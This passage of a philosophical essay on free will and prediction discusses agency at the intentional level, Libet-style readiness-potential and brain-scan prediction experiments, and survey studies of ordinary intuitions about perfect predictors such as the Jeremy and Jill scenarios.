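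Their condition may also exclude too much. Orseau and colleagues mention the network that the Go program AlphaGo used to choose moves, which plays well even without looking ahead. Its full mechanical description is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. But those numbers do not change during a game, so the network would presumably not reach Class III. Anyone who thinks the network is at least a limited agent while it plays will doubt that the condition is necessary.

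### Options at the level of the agent

Christian List is more of a realist about agency. He thinks that if our best explanations of human behaviour refer to beliefs, desires and options, we have good reason to accept that they exist.

A small model illustrates his claim that Ada's options stay open at this level even if the physics is deterministic. Suppose her brain can be in only four states. State 1 always leads to state 3, in which she accepts A, and state 2 always leads to state 4, in which she accepts B. Described as an agent, Ada is "undecided" in both state 1 and state 2, so "undecided" can lead to either job.

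This kind of openness is easy to find. "Someone has tossed a coin" leaves both heads and tails possible, although the coin's exact motion may settle the result, and a coin has no free will. List would agree, since he thinks free will also requires an agent that has intentions and controls what it does. A more serious difficulty is that psychological descriptions can be more or less detailed. If we add how much Ada dislikes A's manager and what she has just remembered about her brother, perhaps nearly all the brain states that fit the description lead her to choose B. Her options would then shrink as our psychological descriptions improved. List needs an independent reason to stop at a level of detail where both jobs remain possible.

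His case that the agent exists does not depend on this. If someone asks why B found a desk for Ada, "because she accepted the job" is a good answer, and would be just as good if she had accepted by letter. A list of all the particles involved would include millions of details that made no difference. One can accept for this reason that Ada is a real agent and still deny that she was able to take A.

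### What the reader can do without

A reader that tracks every molecule in Ada's coffee can predict what the coffee will do without the concept of temperature, but the coffee is still hot because of how its molecules are moving. Similarly, the Martians might never need the concept of wanting to predict what Ada will do, but it could still be true that she wants harder work because of how the particles in her brain are arranged. To show that there is no agent, they would have to discover something about Ada, beyond the fact that they can predict her without the concept.

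A reader that knows only the particles does not observe her perfectly in the sense that matters here, which requires access to her reasoning. It has enough information to work out what she is thinking, but it has not done so. It may also rely on her reasoning without realising it, for example if it makes its forecasts by running a copy of her. And it could not do some things it might want to do without the concept of an agent. Using only physics, it could choose a sequence of sounds that would make her accept A, but it could not make sure that it was telling her the truth unless it knew what the sounds meant to her.

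If the reader found a lookup table in Ada's head, that could count against her being an agent. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table, which its makers have filled with sensible replies to everything anyone might say. We could predict its replies very well by taking the intentional stance, yet many people think it would understand nothing. Dennett required only a pattern in behaviour, and regarded it as a separate question whether a matching pattern exists in the brain. But he thought the brain must work by some compact set of principles, because it can deal with far too many situations to handle them one by one. So the reader is unlikely to find such a table in Ada's head.

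The reader might find something more ordinary, such as that an old habit settles which number she dials and her comparison of the jobs only gives her a story to tell her friends. That would be a good reason to doubt that her deliberation decided anything. A much less capable observer might find this out too, since it would only need to see that she dials the same number whatever she concludes.

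## Brain-based prediction and what people make of it, from 1983

Neuroscientists have searched for brain activity that settles what people will do before they are aware of deciding. In the classic experiment, published in 1983, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to watch a clock, flex a wrist whenever they chose, and report the clock's position when they first felt the urge to move. Shepherd (2015) reports in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* that people felt the urge about 200 milliseconds before they moved, while the readiness potential, a slow electrical change in the brain that typically comes before a voluntary movement, began about 550 milliseconds before. Libet inferred that the brain had started preparing at least 350 milliseconds before the person was aware of wanting to move.

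Aaron Schurger and colleagues later proposed that the readiness potential reflects random noise rather than preparation. On their account, activity in part of the brain drifts up and down, and someone with no reason to move at any particular moment moves when it happens to cross a threshold. Researchers who average only the recordings that ended in a movement will find a steady climb before it, because the activity had to rise to reach the threshold. A similar rise at another time might have died away without causing a movement. The decision would therefore come when the activity crosses the threshold, which is about when people report the urge to move.

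Participants in Libet's experiment had no reason to flex at one moment rather than another, whereas Ada spends five hours weighing her reasons. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments in which the readiness potential seems to be absent before more deliberate choices. But *To jump or not to jump* reports finding it in people about to make a 192-metre bungee jump, and it looked much the same as before a one-metre jump. Someone standing on the platform, though, has presumably already decided to jump and only has to pick the moment. Similarly, a readiness potential before Ada dials would show that she was about to move her finger, but wouldn't explain why she had chosen B.

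### Predictions that are right 60 per cent of the time

Ada's reader predicts which of two jobs she will take, not when she will move. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues tried something closer to this in 2008, using brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press. They could do so several seconds ahead with about 60 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In a later study, which Shepherd describes, people watched changing letters and numbers on a screen. They decided spontaneously whether to add or subtract the numbers, and memorised the letter they saw when they decided. Activity near the front of the brain predicted the choice up to four seconds earlier with 59.5 per cent accuracy.

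It is tempting to conclude that the brain had decided four seconds early and the scanner read the decision badly. But the scanner may instead have detected a leaning, such as a preference for whichever operation the person had not just used. Let b be the probability that a person does what her early brain activity favours, and r the probability that the scanner correctly reads what it favours. The scanner is right if it reads the activity correctly and she follows it, or if it misreads the activity and she goes against it, so

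accuracy = br + (1 − b)(1 − r).

If she has already decided, b is 1, and an accuracy of 60 per cent means the scanner reads her correctly 60 per cent of the time. If the scanner reads her perfectly, r is 1, and 60 per cent accuracy means she has only a 60 per cent leaning. An 80 per cent leaning that the scanner reads correctly two-thirds of the time would also give 60 per cent. Better scanners could help separate these explanations, because accuracy approaches b as r approaches 1. Shepherd expects accuracy to improve, but points out that even an 80 per cent bias towards adding would not be surprising.

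Psychologists can sometimes predict behaviour better without a brain scanner. In one experiment, people heard a recording of someone apparently having a seizure and believed it was live. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent got up to help before the recording ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought five others were nearby. If the two groups were equal in size, someone who knew only which group each person was in could predict that the first group would help and the second would not, and be right 77 per cent of the time. Shepherd finds such results harder to dismiss than Libet's, because people seldom notice these influences. These influences are a problem for Ada's self-government, whether or not anyone predicts her, if, for example, the number of people in the room affects her choice more than her reasons do.

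### Cancelling a movement that a computer has detected

Libet did not deny free will. He thought a person could still veto a movement after the brain had begun preparing it. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a 2016 experiment in which Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a game to test how late people can cancel a movement. After a green light came on, players waited about two seconds and could then press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light came on. At first the red light came on at random times. The researchers used brain recordings from this phase to train a computer to recognise the readiness potential. In the next phase, the computer turned on the red light when it predicted that a player was about to press. Its predictions were imperfect and covered only whether and when someone would move.

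*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* reports that players could still cancel a movement if the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before it, even if the readiness potential had already begun. If the light came on later, they could not avoid moving. According to *Probing for Intentions*, Matsuhashi and Hallett put this point of no return at about 130 milliseconds. It probably varies from one movement to the next, so it may be impossible to tell in a single case whether someone has passed it.

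The red light in effect tells the player that the computer predicts she is about to move. She can make the prediction false until about 200 milliseconds before she would move, but after that it will come true even though she has seen it. The experiment is a small, real example of the difference between predicting someone silently and telling her the prediction.

The players' stopping is weaker evidence for Libet's veto, because they stopped when they saw a signal, not on their own initiative. Han-Gue Jo and colleagues came closer to testing a self-initiated veto when they asked an expert meditator to notice the urge to flex and then wait as long as possible. The meditator waited for up to three seconds. This suggests that the readiness potential may prepare an urge that some people can reject, though the evidence comes from only one person.

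Libet seems to have thought that the conscious mind vetoed actions independently of brain activity. *Predict or classify* rejects this and holds that specific brain networks carry out the veto. If so, a more capable observer who could scan those networks might predict vetoes too.

In *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* (2026), Kansala, Cicek and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from earlier prediction studies. They assume determinism and argue that the feeling of deciding probably has no effect on what people do. They compare it to superstition in B. F. Skinner's pigeons. The pigeons received food at regular intervals whatever they did, and came to repeat whatever they had been doing just before it arrived. On this view, a person feels a wish to move just before she moves, and learns to mistake the wish for the cause.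 Kansala and colleagues also cite an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the brain influenced which finger participants moved, although the participants felt they had chosen freely.

That experiment is good evidence that people can be wrong about why they moved a finger, but neither it nor the order of events shows that their reasons never make a difference. Ada's conscious reasoning could begin after some brain activity that helps to predict her choice and still be one of the causes of that choice, just as the second runner in a relay starts after the first and still affects the result.

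### Jeremy and the supercomputer

No scanner comes close to Ada's reader, so researchers have used stories to find out what people would think of such a reader. Compatibilist and incompatibilist philosophers had long claimed that ordinary people agreed with them about free will. In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005), two from each side, tested these claims by asking ordinary people.

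The researchers told students about a supercomputer that works from all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world in March 2150, twenty years before a man called Jeremy Hall is born. It deduces that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. In other versions, he saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging. Most students thought that such a computer was impossible. Some said that it could never collect enough data, or that chaos or quantum theory ruled it out. Others said that people could defy a prediction once they learned of it. The researchers asked them to suppose that the computer existed anyway and that Jeremy did not know about the prediction. Each student then answered one question about one version. The table gives the number who answered yes.

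| What Jeremy does | Did he act of his own free will? | Does he deserve blame or praise? | Could he have chosen not to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robs the bank | 16 of 21 | 15 of 18 | 14 of 21 |
| Saves the child | 15 of 22 | 16 of 18 | 8 of 21 |
| Goes jogging | 15 of 19 | not asked | 6 of 14 |

Seventy-six per cent of students thought that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, although a computer had predicted it before he was born. The groups were very small, but Nahmias and colleagues found that between 70 and 85 per cent gave similar answers in almost all their pilot surveys. Most students also thought that Jeremy deserved praise for saving the child, while most of those in another group thought he could not have chosen otherwise. This pattern fits Frankfurt's view, but different students answered the two questions, so it does not show that any one of them held both opinions.

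Some students said Jeremy was free because the computer's prediction was based on what he decides to do. This resembles Origen's reply about God, though the computer calculates Jeremy's decision instead of seeing it. Nahmias and colleagues wondered whether some students had already reconciled free will with God's foreknowledge, and so did not find a computer's foreknowledge threatening.

### Jill and the brain scanner

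In a 2012 book, Sam Harris tried to persuade readers that free will is an illusion by telling a story about a perfect brain scanner, which, unlike Jeremy's computer, examines the brain itself. In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson gave a similar story to 147 students at Georgia State University and analysed the answers of the 122 who passed checks on comprehension and attention.

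In the story, a woman called Jill agrees to wear a lightweight cap for a month. It lets neuroscientists predict everything she will think or decide before she is aware of it, but they cannot change anything in her brain. They predict her votes for President and Governor. She sometimes tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. The students rated their agreement with various statements on a seven-point scale.

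- 91 per cent agreed that Jill voted for Governor of her own free will, and 90 per cent that she was responsible for how she voted.
- 87 per cent agreed that what she did during the experiment was up to her.
- 12 per cent agreed that people would not have free will if this technology existed.
- 21 per cent agreed that Jill's reasons had no effect on what she did.

Students who thought reasons would have no effect were also more likely to deny free will and responsibility. Unlike the students who read about Jeremy, 80 per cent thought the technology was possible. Nahmias and Thompson think it is impossible in practice. They add that if conscious deliberation depends on brain processes, some deliberations probably have results that nobody could perfectly predict before those processes had occurred.

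Results were very different for a second version, in which the neuroscientists can also alter Jill's brain without her noticing, and do so to change one of her votes. Of 166 participants, 80 per cent said that she lacked free will when the neuroscientists altered her brain activity, and 74 per cent said that she was not responsible. So whether people judge Jill to be free depends on what is done to her. They also seem to see a difference between manipulated and merely determined choices, a difference that Pereboom's argument about Professor Plum denies.

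The neuroscientists leave Jill's other vote alone, but only 74 per cent of participants thought she made that choice of her own free will, compared with 91 per cent when the scientists had no power to interfere. The share who held her responsible fell less, from 90 to 83 per cent. This is roughly what one might expect if people thought, like Frankfurt, that an unused power to interfere does not remove responsibility. But the scientists do use their power on one of her votes, so some participants may have suspected that they had affected this one too.

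*It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) reports three experiments with stories of this kind. The second emphasised that the mind is physical, while the third replaced the scanner with mind-readers and suggested that the mind is not physical. The results were similar each time, with most people withholding free will or responsibility only when manipulation was possible. It apparently matters little to people whether a mind that can be perfectly read is physical, as long as the reader does not interfere with it.

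Nahmias and Thompson think people stop holding someone responsible when they believe that other causes have replaced her reasons. In an earlier experiment that supports this, people attributed more freedom and responsibility to a person when a story explained her actions by her thoughts, desires and plans than when it explained them by chemical reactions and neural processes, though both stories were equally deterministic. If a reader published an account of Ada's choice purely in terms of particles, many people might conclude that she had not chosen freely. They might change their minds if it described the same events as her coming to prefer harder work.

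### Whether people accept the story they read

These results support compatibilism only if people imagine the perfect predictor that the story describes. In *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2015) suspected that many do not. They thought people assume that choices are undetermined and carry this assumption into the story even where the story contradicts it, an effect they called "intrusion".

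They gave Jill's story, word for word, to people in the United States who took part online, and analysed 102 sets of answers. Of those who read the version without manipulation, 94 per cent said that Jill chose freely. Most of these people also said that she could have done something else:

| Could Jill have voted differently? | Prediction: those who said she was free | Manipulation: those who said she was not free |
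|---|---|---|
| After the brain activity occurred | 69% | 12% |
| Once she was aware of how she would vote | 81% | 26% |
| By changing her mind at that point | 84% | 21% |

Sixty per cent of those who thought Jill was free answered yes to all three questions. In a simpler story, where scientists predict which hand she will use to press a button, only 24 per cent of those who thought she was free said she could have used the other hand after the brain activity occurred. But 62 per cent said she could have changed her mind once she was aware of which hand she would use.

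Some people may have meant only that Jill could have voted differently if her brain activity had been different. Rose and colleagues therefore asked another group whether someone with exactly the same brain activity could still decide to use the other hand. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 5.2 when the scientists only predicted her choice and 3.1 when they manipulated it. In another experiment, people imagined that someone recreated the universe exactly as it was just before Jill decided. When the scientists only predicted her choice, 69 per cent thought there was some chance that she would use either hand this time. This suggests that they were imagining an undetermined choice, which the story allows.

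Rose and colleagues conclude that people are probably not comfortable with perfect prediction, because they reject it without saying so. The evidence that many people imagine an undetermined choice is strong, but it is less clear whether those people have misread the story. Every prediction in the story is right, and Rose and colleagues take this to imply that Jill could not have done otherwise. But a predictor that is always right might still have been capable of error. Someone who says that Jill could have changed her mind, though she never would have, may have understood the story correctly.

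That defence does not help people who expect the predictor to make mistakes. In 2020 Thomas Nadelhoffer, one of the researchers who had written about Jeremy in 2005, and Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols asked people how likely Jeremy was to do something other than what the computer predicted. The only answer consistent with the story is zero. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024) reports that 79 per cent of people who read a concrete story in the 2020 study gave compatibilist answers, but only 27 per cent both did so and put the chance at zero. So about two-thirds of the apparent compatibilists had not fully accepted the story.

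### How the dispute stands

Inarimori and colleagues, who surveyed the field, think researchers cannot yet say whether most people are compatibilists or incompatibilists. People's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a study by Nichols and Knobe, people read about a universe where earlier events completely cause everything that happens. Asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86 per cent said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in that universe and burns down his house to kill his wife and children, and 72 per cent of them said he was fully responsible. Intrusion does not explain this difference, because in stories about human behaviour it was more common in the abstract versions than in the concrete ones.

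Another explanation is that people who deny responsibility misunderstand determinism in the opposite way, taking it to mean that what a person wants and decides has no effect on what she does. When Murray and Nahmias rewrote the abstract stories to rule out this misreading, fewer people made the mistake and more attributed free will and responsibility. This suggests that the mistake accounts for at least some of the incompatibilist answers, but researchers disagree about how many.

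Feltz and Millan tested something very close to Pike's argument. In their story, God has always known that a man named John will kill his wife, and this knowledge makes it impossible for John not to kill her. On average, people still said that John had free will and was responsible. Feltz and Millan concluded that many people attribute free will no matter what. But Andow and Cova found that people who answered this way often thought John's mental states still had an effect. When the researchers stated explicitly that his mental states had no effect, most people denied that he was free or responsible.

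In 2023 Nadelhoffer and two colleagues found signs that most participants misunderstood determinism. They excluded people who failed a basic test on determinism, then showed each of the others four statements that the researchers considered mistaken. The share who agreed with at least one was 67 per cent in the group tested for intrusion, 98 per cent in the group tested for the belief that mental states do nothing, and 95 per cent in the group tested for confusing determinism with fate. Inarimori and colleagues take seriously the possibility that most people don't understand determinism well enough to have real intuitions about it. They suggest that researchers try training participants first, or explaining determinism with film clips.

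However, the test may exaggerate the problem. One statement was that John could have decided not to have French fries, even though his decision was completely caused. The researchers counted agreement as a mistake, but David Lewis, who understood determinism well, would have agreed.

### What a survey can settle

If people clearly understood the story, their answers would show whether perfect prediction conflicts with the ordinary concept of free will. Philosophers who claim that it obviously does would then have to explain why so few people notice a conflict. Nahmias and colleagues think that common opinion shifts the burden of proof in this way but does not resolve the problem of free will.

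A survey cannot show whether anyone's choices satisfy the ordinary concept of free will. Most people who think that Jill voted freely seem to assume that her reasons influenced her vote. If a scan showed that Ada would have dialled B out of habit whatever she concluded, the same people, with the same idea of free will, might well deny that she chose freely. And if the ordinary concept turned out to require an undetermined choice, asking more people would not tell us whether Ada's choice was undetermined.

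The survey questions are also mainly about free will and responsibility, so they do not show whether people would object to the brain reading itself. Jill agreed to wear the cap, and nobody asked the students what they would think if the neuroscientists had scanned her without telling her.
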